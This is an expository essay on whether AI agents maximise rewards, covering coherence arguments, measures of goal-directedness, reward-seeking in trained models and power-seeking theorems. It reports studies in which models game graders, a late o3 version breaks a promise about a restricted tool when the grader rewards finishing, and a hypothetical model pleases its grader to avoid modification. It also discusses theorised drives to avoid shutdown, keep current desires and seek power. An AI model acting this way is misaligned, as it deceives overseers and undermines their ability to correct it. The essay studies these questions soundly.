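So whether "this agent maximises a reward" predicts anything depends on which rewards the observer allows before looking at the behaviour. Suppose an experimenter puts the three levers in a new order each day, shows the bird the order, and lets it press once. A deterministic policy picks one of three positions for each of the six possible orders, so there are 3⁶ = 729 such policies.

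| What the reward may depend on | Number of policies that some reward makes the only best one |
|---|---|
| Whether seeds come out | 2 |
| The position pressed | 3 |
| The position pressed and the day's order | 729 |

If the bird cares only about seeds, and is not indifferent to them, it must press the best lever every day or the worst lever every day. Two days of watching could refute this hypothesis, but any behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that the bird maximises some reward on positions and orders.

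### Does coherence imply having a goal?

This problem is central to a dispute about advanced AI. Some researchers have argued that a capable system will act as if it maximised expected utility, because others could otherwise exploit it with money pumps and similar schemes. They inferred that it would pursue goals in the world and resist anything that got in the way. Rohin Shah objected to this inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018).

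The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets outcomes be anything, including complete histories that contain the agent's actions. If outcomes are defined this way, the proof above shows that every policy maximises some utility function. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility, though neither seems to be trying to achieve anything.

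A money pump no longer shows that an agent is irrational when outcomes are histories. An agent that pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A has wasted its money if it cares only about what it ends up holding. But it may enjoy the swapping itself, as people enjoy riding a carousel, and then it has spent its money on something it wanted.

The axioms still restrict preferences between lotteries. A designer who wants to limit expected cost violates the independence axiom, even though each outcome is a whole history. But a policy shows only which available lottery the agent chose in one environment, and that choice alone can't show that the agent's other preferences are inconsistent.

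Richard Ngo made a similar point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Any behaviour counts as coherent if coherence means having consistent preferences over whole trajectories, but defining it as having consistent preferences over momentary states of the world leaves out ordinary concerns about how things come about.

The usual reply is that real agents care about much simpler things than complete histories. A company wants profit and a bird wants seeds, and an agent that keeps losing such things through its own choices has a reason to change. Katja Grace develops this idea in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace accepts that a utility function can describe any behaviour, but argues that an agent with conflicting preferences will tend to notice what it loses because of the conflicts. As it removes them, it becomes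 more effective at pursuing whatever it cares about, and so more goal-directed.

Shah answers that the conclusion then rests on an assumption about what the agent cares about, which the theorem does not provide. Replacing histories with states of the world may not be enough either, because a detailed enough state includes the wear on each lever and the traces in the bird's memory, and so records much of what the bird did. The theorem excludes much behaviour only if the outcomes are coarse, like the number of helpings of seeds. It would be reasonable to assume that animals and companies have preferences over coarse outcomes, because people have watched them adapt to obstacles, but somebody has to check whether a new kind of agent does.

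### Must an incoherent agent lose out?

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. It argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if the agent prefers another available strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from assumed axioms and does not mention dominated strategies.

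The weak point of the money-pump argument is completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences, such as one with no view on how many songs a helping of seeds is worth, can avoid a money pump by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. Shah grants that an agent will be coherent and asks what follows, whereas Thornley considers agents with preferences over a limited range of outcomes, where incoherence is possible, and denies that it must leave them worse off.

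John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can often gain by committing itself in advance. Suppose a bird wants both helpings and songs, has no exchange rate between them, and accepts a swap only if it loses neither. Tomorrow it will get one of two offers, each with probability one half:

- five extra helpings for one song;
- five extra songs for one helping.

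The bird would refuse either offer. But if it committed tonight to accepting whichever one came, it would expect to gain (5 − 1)/2 = 2 helpings and 2 songs. This gives the bird a reason to act as if it had an exchange rate between helpings and songs.

The argument generalises to any single environment. If the bird can randomise between policies, the pairs of expected helpings and songs it can achieve form a convex set, which contains every point on the line between any two of its members. By a standard result about convex sets, a policy maximises some weighted sum of expected helpings and songs if no other policy achieves more of both. This differs from the trivial result because the sum depends only on helpings and songs, not on which levers the bird pressed.

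A defender of Thornley can answer that the bird still has no fixed exchange rate. It may use one set of weights today and another in tomorrow's environment without choosing a dominated policy in either. The pressure towards completeness therefore applies only to choices the agent can foresee and plan for together. An agent that plans far ahead may face this pressure in many of its choices, but the pressure depends on the agent's foresight as well as its preferences.

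### Does it help to prefer simple rewards?

An observer could allow every reward but give more weight to simple ones. In the experiment with rearranged levers, listing an arbitrary policy takes about 9.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 729. With five levers there are 120 orders, and listing a policy takes about 279 bits. "The bird likes seeds" is equally short however many levers there are. If that description fits the bird's first twenty presses, an observer has good reason to expect it to fit the next one.

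Simplicity is less helpful for deciding what the bird wants, because the reward built from its policy can also be short. For example, "0 for pressing the lever most likely to release seeds, and −1 for any other" is nearly as short as a reward for seeds. If that is the bird's reward, it wants to press a certain lever and doesn't care whether seeds come out.

The difficulty grows if the agent may make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analyse it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). For a bird that always presses the best lever, these explanations all fit:

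| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action for the reward | 1 for seeds |
| Picks the worst action for the reward | −1 for seeds |
| Picks the best action for the reward | 0 for doing what the bird does, −1 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and does what the bird does | 0 for everything |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the sensible explanation in the first row is never much simpler than the others. The complexity K of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

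1. Any pair of a planner and a reward that fits the behaviour gives a program for π: run the planner on the reward. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a constant.
2. Given the shortest program for π, a few extra lines turn it into either of the last two explanations in the table. Their complexity is therefore at most K(π) plus another constant.
3. Both explanations are thus within a constant of the simplest pair of all, whatever that is. The constant depends on the programming language but not on the policy.

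Flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner flip it back also adds only a constant, which covers the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of human behaviour is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to separate what people want from the ways they go wrong.

All four explanations predict the same presses, so the result doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting the bird's behaviour. But it matters to someone who wants to help the bird, because if the second explanation is right, the kindest thing would be to remove the seeds. To rule that explanation out, the observer must make an assumption about the planner that behaviour alone can't confirm, for example that the bird usually chooses well when the choice is easy.

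### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than some alternative does. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two descriptions of a system. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description.

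The rearranged levers illustrate such a comparison. Suppose the bird presses the best lever on five days, each with a different order. A device whose rule assigns each order one of three positions at random would do this with probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243. An agent that is equally likely to like or dislike seeds would do it with probability 1/2. If both descriptions started out equally probable, the agent is now about 122 times as probable as the device.

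Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which devices the observer considers. If the best lever always has a red mark, "press the lever with the red mark" is a very simple rule that fits the behaviour as well as reward maximisation does. The observer would have to move the mark to tell the two apart. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative.

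Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Given a utility function, they measure how well they can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues it, more or less reliably. They model this noisy behaviour by making an action's probability grow exponentially with its value. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting version of this model gives to the agent's actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

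If a bird that is supposed to want seeds always presses lever 1, a model of a very reliable bird predicts each press with a probability close to 1, compared with 1/3 for guessing. The score per press is log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible with three levers. If the bird always presses lever 2, the noisy model can never give that lever a probability above 0.35, so the score is at most 0.04. A bird that presses at random scores 0.

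The proof that any policy is optimal applies again if the utility function can depend on which lever the bird presses. If pressing lever 2 has a utility of 1, a bird that always presses it gets the maximum score, log 3. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness with respect to chosen variables, and an agent whose actions can't affect those variables scores 0. The twitching robot may be highly goal-directed with respect to twitching but have no goal concerning anything else in the room.

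### Do trained models pursue their reward?

With a trained system, there is a definite candidate for the reward it maximises: the one its developers used in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that we should not expect a trained policy to have that reward as its goal. In a simple training method, the update after an action is

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | h),

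where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a small positive number, G is the return and the last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely after history h. The return controls how strongly the update reinforces an action. Nothing in the formula requires the resulting policy to represent the return or to plan for it. A bird trained this way to press lever 1 may simply have the habit of pressing lever 1.

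AIXI is different because it computes which actions will bring the most reward and takes them. Turner argues that we can't conclude a policy wants reward just because reward shaped it, but his argument doesn't rule out that training sometimes produces a policy that does. If a model happens to reason about how to score well, and this reasoning leads to high scores, the update will reinforce the reasoning too. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) says that training makes a well-rewarded behaviour more skilled and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations.

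Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this motivation, reward-seeking, from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points hacks its reward without having any concept of reward. A language model seeks reward without hacking it if it notices that it could cheat to pass some tests but does the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating.

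A model that seeks reward and a model that pursues its developers' goals behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish the two by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs. A fixed habit would not depend on them, so the test could show that a model is not seeking reward.

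Stating the grader's preference in a prompt does not work well, since a model may recognise a test. In one transcript from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model sides with users over the grader because it thinks that is what graders will reward. The researchers instead train beliefs into the model with synthetic documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers:

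1. They write documents in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader may prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. Each party's preference gets about 4,600 documents.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
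3. They give both copies the same coding tasks. The grader gap is the share of answers with comprehensions from the first copy minus the share from the second.

A model that uses comprehensions 70% of the time, whatever it believes, has a gap of 0. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so that the model can't imitate those responses.

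The test turned out to need documents that give two parties opposing preferences. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues used documents that gave only one party's preference, and tested models they had trained to please a known party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and used comprehensions. The information about the law had changed its belief about what the leadership wanted, so the test failed to identify whom it was trying to please.

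The two-party version passed this check. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party for models trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It also gave a larger gap for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its reward. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 without that training.

### What happened during o3's training

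Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader against other parties rose during the run. Its tendency to favour one of those other parties over another changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model was not simply becoming more responsive to instructions from anyone.

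They also tested something more serious than coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task later turns out to require that tool. One set of documents states that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set states that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task.

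| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column divides the odds of breaking the promise in one condition by the odds in the other. For the late version, the odds are 87 to 13 in one condition and 9 to 91 in the other, a ratio of about 68. The researchers use the logarithm of this ratio for their main coding results, because a difference in percentage points has little room to grow when a behaviour is already very rare or very common.

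A reward constructed afterwards could fit either copy's behaviour. But the hypothesis that the model seeks the grader's approval predicts the direction of the difference between the copies before anyone runs them. A late version that cared mainly about its developers' wishes would have produced the opposite pattern.

The evidence covers only o3 before safety training, on coding and honesty tasks, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The documents may also do more than change one belief. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. Swapping the preferences cancels an influence that is the same in both copies, but not one that makes the grader's documents more persuasive than the leadership's. The researchers matched the documents for length and variety to reduce that risk. In some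 environments, the models also rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.

The result may not carry over to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against Meinke's view, stated two days later, that models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking, at least as a claim about every model trained with reinforcement learning.

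Evidence from inside other models agrees with the o3 results. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents more and less exploitable environments differently, and that the distinction grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation.

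### When should training produce reward-seekers?

Habits and reward-seeking can both earn high rewards, so the reward alone does not determine which one training will produce, but the variety of the training may. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, divided equally among 100 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can be reinforced at most ten times, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000.

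*Physics of RL*, an essay on a mathematical toy model of training, turns this intuition into a scaling law. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The diversity needed, plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales, is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

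In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes mathematically which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want measurements of these pressures to give the field a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The toy model's hypothesis about variety concerns how often a trait appears, so experiments could test it by changing the variety of training while keeping the amount the same.

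Other motives would spread for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that fit training about equally well, and that focusing on reward alone misses some that are at least as plausible. For example, a model might please its grader only to stop its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues' test counts such a model as reward-seeking, and can't distinguish it from one that values the grader's approval for its own sake. The two could behave very differently once the grader lost its power over them.

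## Does a reward chosen at random favour some behaviour over others?

Every behaviour is optimal for some reward, but some behaviours may be optimal for far more rewards than others. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would tend to take some of the same steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because those steps help with almost any goal. This tendency, called instrumental convergence, would let an observer predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal.

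Alexander Turner studied this question by counting how many rewards favour each action. The answer depends on the reward's inputs. Most utilities over observation histories favour actions that keep options open. If utilities can also depend on the agent's own actions, this tendency disappears, at least in a deterministic environment. Rewards for single states fall between these two cases.

### A screen with two pixels

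Suppose an agent watches a screen with two pixels, both off. It acts three times, each time choosing a pixel to flip, and sees the image after each action. If it flips pixel 1 first, that pixel lights up and the image freezes, so its remaining two actions have no effect. A marker on the screen shows "dead" if the image has frozen and "alive" otherwise.

Write 10 for the image with only pixel 1 lit, 01 for the image with only pixel 2 lit, and so on. An agent that flips pixel 1 first always sees 10, 10, 10, marked "dead". An agent that flips pixel 2 first can bring about any of four observation histories, all marked "alive":

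- 01, 11, 01;
- 01, 11, 10;
- 01, 00, 10;
- 01, 00, 01.

If each of the five histories gets a random utility between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to have the highest. Four of the five begin by flipping pixel 2, so 4/5 of these random assignments favour flipping pixel 2 first.

Now suppose the utility also depends on actions. The agent with the frozen screen can still press two more buttons in four different ways. These look the same on the screen, but they now count as four histories with separate utilities. Each first flip now leads to four histories, so half of random utilities favour each first flip.

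Finally, suppose only the last observation matters, as it would if the last image stayed on the screen forever and the agent cared about its average reward per step. Flipping pixel 1 first leads to 10 marked "dead", while flipping pixel 2 first can lead to 01 or 10 marked "alive". Two of the three possible last observations therefore come from flipping pixel 2 first, so 2/3 of random rewards favour it.

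| What the utility may depend on | Outcomes if pixel 1 is first | Outcomes if pixel 2 is first | Share favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The last observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Only the last marker | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All observations and actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The differences are much larger with 100 pixels and 50 steps. An agent that keeps control after its first flip then has 100⁴⁹ = 10⁹⁸ possible observation histories and about 3 × 10²⁹ possible last images, while an agent with a frozen screen has one of each. Random utilities over observation histories or last images nearly always favour keeping control, but exceptions are far rarer for observation histories. If the utilities also depend on actions, exactly half still favour keeping control.

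If the screen also showed which button the agent had just pressed, the first case would become the same as the last. The agent with the frozen screen would then have four possible observation histories too, and random utilities over observations would no longer favour either flip.

### What "most" means

These fractions assume that each utility is drawn independently at random, but Turner's general argument doesn't require probabilities. Let d be the history with the frozen screen, h₁, …, hₙ the histories that begin with pixel 2, and u any utility function for which d is strictly best.

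1. For each hᵢ, make a new utility function by swapping the numbers that u gives to d and hᵢ. Now hᵢ is strictly best, so the new function favours pixel 2. This gives n new functions.
2. Two different starting points never lead to the same new function. Its best history shows which swap produced it, and undoing that swap recovers u.
3. So for every function that favours pixel 1, there are at least n that favour pixel 2.

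"Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange a utility function's numbers among the histories. For any utility function, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 in at least n/(n + 1) of these rearrangements. When histories include actions, swapping the four histories on one side with the four on the other turns every function that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so the two groups are equally large.

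*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders and a fruit does in the other four, so 2/3 of the orders favour staying alive.

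The claim becomes one about probability if an observer considers every rearrangement of a utility function as likely as the original. The observer learns nothing new from it about an agent known to want the frozen screen, since that agent's utility function is one of the minority.

When chance affects the results, the argument compares sets of lotteries. It works if the lotteries available after one action include n separate copies of those available after the other, where each copy is made by relabelling the outcomes. Chance can easily prevent an exact match. For example, no relabelling turns a 50-50 gamble into a 60-40 one.

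Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the first results of this kind, for rewards on states that the agent can see. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the highest expected return from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is an average over random rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out what the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the rest of the return into an average reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

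If one state offers a copy of another's options and perhaps more, an agent there provably has at least as much power for most rewards. Under a further condition on which states the agent can reach by other routes, moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal for most rewards. This tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. With γ = 0, only the next state counts, and independent random rewards favour each available next state equally often.

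### What consistent preferences reveal

The same counts apply to preference orderings that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because swapping two histories in such an ordering swaps their utilities. So if 4/5 of the rearrangements of a utility function favour pixel 2, 4/5 of the rearrangements of the matching preference ordering do too.

This is relevant to the dispute about whether coherence implies having a goal. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to choose its flips by tossing a coin or to maximise a random utility over observation histories. The observer's probability that the system is a maximiser rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, if it flips pixel 2 first, and falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, if it flips pixel 1 first.

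If the utility can depend on actions too, every sequence of three button presses is equally likely to be best, so the maximiser behaves exactly like the coin-tosser and the observer learns nothing by watching. This is the statistical version of Shah's twitching robot. If the observer starts out treating the histories alike, knowing that an agent has consistent preferences helps predict what it will do when those preferences are over observations alone, but not, in this environment, when they also cover actions.

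### Rewards that people would write

Designers write short rules rather than drawing a separate number for each history, so an observer might give more weight to simple rewards. Suppose the observer weights utility functions as AIXI weights environments, halving the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program. A program for one of the n swapped functions generally has to specify which history to swap, which takes about log₂ n bits. Each swapped function may then have only about 1/n of the original's weight, and all n together may weigh no more than the original, apart from a constant factor. The argument therefore no longer guarantees odds that grow with n.

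Simple rewards could still favour keeping options open, but an observer has to look at the rewards themselves to tell whether they do. On the two-pixel screen, rewarding each change of image favours pixel 2, while rewarding each step without a change is equally simple and favours pixel 1.

Turner also considered rewards that depend on a few features of a state, which can make the tendency stronger or weaker. Suppose an agent can go left, where it can stop on either of two squares marked with triangles, or right, where it can stop on a circle or a star. If each square has its own random reward, each side has two chances of containing the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the shape, both triangles have the same reward, so the left has one chance and the right has two, which favours going right.

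In another of Turner's examples, the features are the coordinates of the final position. Going left ends at (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1). A reward that multiplies the coordinates by weights a and b is worth −a − b on the left and a + b on the right. Swapping the weights changes neither total, so a reward that favours the left still favours it after the swap. The permutation argument therefore doesn't show whether most rewards favour left or right.

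An agent in the strategy game StarCraft might be rewarded for the resources it holds at the end, with a weight for each resource. Any positive weight encourages the agent to survive and collect that resource, but if every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away. A designer would rarely choose only negative weights, so the rewards people would write for this game may favour survival even more than random ones do.

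### Agents that are not optimal

The early theorems describe optimal policies, which real agents fall short of. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making procedure takes some setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that leads to A, there are n rearrangements that lead to B, and all the resulting settings are different. The same counting argument then applies.

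Many poor decision-makers pass this test. A Pac-Man player that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility runs into the ghost for only two of the six orders. A player that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also avoids the ghost two thirds of the time. But a player that runs into the ghost whatever its utilities is not retargetable.

Chess programs show a related effect. Looking further ahead helps a program win even if it scores positions at random. The best of many random scores is usually higher than the best of a few, so the program tends to choose moves that leave it more legal moves later, which is useful in chess.

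Turner and Tadepalli also treat training as a decision-making procedure, with the reward function as its adjustable input and the trained policy's behaviour as its result. They speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget, since designers could use them to bring about more outcomes. If so, such methods would, for most reward functions, produce agents that keep their options open.

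Counting the random rewards that favour a behaviour is informative when one choice keeps the larger set of outcomes within reach, as staying alive does. At the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, an agent has five actions, and 4/5 of random rewards for the first action favour something other than moving down. The same is true of each of the other actions, so the count doesn't show that moving down is unusual.

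In May 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post on how the tendency grows with the number of options. Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Turner added nearly the same note to the post that introduced the pixel example. Turner's reasons are that training need not make reward a policy's goal, as argued earlier, and that real policies are not optimal.

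One reply is that developers often use algorithms that would reach an optimal policy with enough training. Anyone who expects an agent to behave well only because its training stops before that point should be able to explain why. The note also does not dispute that the mathematics applies to an agent that plans with its own utility function. But the count would then have to cover the goals that training tends to produce, which the theorems do not describe.

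### Which tendencies survive when actions count?

Because real agents can care about their own choices, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an agent random desires about whole worlds, including what the agent does in them. The strength of the agent's desire for each world has the same average, is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it, and is independent of the strength of its other desires.

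Gallow proves that, in a single decision between any two acts, an agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C are each an even gamble between two worlds, and no two acts share a possible world. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for A and about 0.71 for B and C. Extreme values are therefore more common for A, which is best about 37% of the time and worst equally often, while B and C are each best about 32% of the time. The agent has a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

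Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. One favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent sees a different prize on each of five days. Each day it can take that day's prize or wait, but it must take the last prize if it gets that far. If its desires for the five resulting worlds come from the same distribution, the first prize is best 1/5 of the time, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

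This differs from Turner's result, in which including actions removes the tendency, because taking a prize in Gallow's game ends the choices. Turner's agent can still press buttons after the screen freezes, so it has as many choices as before. If that two-pixel agent also had to stop acting when the screen froze, the count would be four against one even with actions included.

The other bias is towards an agent keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two worlds by its present standards. If it changes them, it gets a third world. When its desires for all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its present desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many, but not all, other decisions.

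Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Having more choices later can conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing allows more possible plans, so an agent with random desires may well prefer it. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

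### When is power useful by default?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. The agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution with three properties: rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability, no region of possible utilities has probability zero, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

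Suppose we remove the marker from the two-pixel screen and let the utility depend only on the last image. An agent that flips pixel 1 first always ends with 10, while one that flips pixel 2 first can end with either 10 or 01. Flipping pixel 2 first is therefore never worse, and strictly better for the half of random utilities that rank 01 above 10. If the agent tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it flips pixel 2 first with probability 3/4.

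Tarsney proves a result for each of four ways in which option A can give more power than option B:

| How A's lotteries compare with B's | Chance that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others | More than half |
| All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range | 1 |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and others | At least half |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's range | More than half |

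"Strictly inside" means that the agent can take any lottery in B, move a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in A. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can therefore always do slightly better with A than with B.

Gallow objects that a similar definition of power makes the claim that power is valuable true almost by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even simple results have consequences. If B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept some small risk of a bad result to get A. Survival also fits the definition if the agent could match the effects of its own destruction by staying alive and doing nothing.

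Often, though, neither option gives more power in any of these senses. Suppose there are three outcomes. With option 1, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. With option 2, it gets one outcome with probability 3/5 and each of the other two with probability 1/5.

| The agent's utilities, in some order | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
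| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses option 1 to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses option 2 for a better chance of the one good outcome. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict the choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

The prediction is firmer for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power unless their alternatives were already very good or getting it meant giving up a lot. The theorems predict much less in a world where many agents limit one another and seeking power is risky.

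Tarsney leaves preferences about the agent's own actions for later work, but suggests a partial reply to the worry that they remove the tendency to seek power. Someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Such preferences make each choice harder to predict, but the usefulness of power could still make the agent more likely to seek it than not.

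### From keeping options open to taking over

A further objection is that the theorems prove less than arguments about dangerous AI need. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only conjecture that agents would gather resources in ways that leave others with less. Tarsney agrees that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order.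 But when agents want different things and won't give way, more power for one probably means less for another.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting itself with an imagined place called Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can explore but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. In a similar version of the two-pixel screen, flipping pixel 1 at the first step would open a screen saver where the agent could pick any of ten patterns at each of its two remaining steps. That choice would lead to 100 possible observation histories and the alternative to four, so about 96% of random utilities would favour flipping pixel 1.

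Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. Either agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or agents would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which makes counting states a poor guide to what agents will do. A defender can accept the second point and count only the differences that affect plausible rewards, as in Turner's examples with features. If a reward depends only on paperclips and Dreamland has none, all of Dreamland counts as one outcome. This saves the argument, but its conclusion then depends on what agents are likely to care about.

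Thorstad also questions why rearranged utilities should matter. Someone who gives a utility of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her acts on those values, not on luck in avoiding the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, designers choose an AI system's training, and the system may learn what people value. As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing its own goal.

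Turner and colleagues say that an observer may be unsure which reward a future agent will have, and Tarsney likewise uses random utilities to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. Neither shows that training resembles a random draw. Tarsney says that developers might give agents goals that make them avoid power or use it well, but adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.
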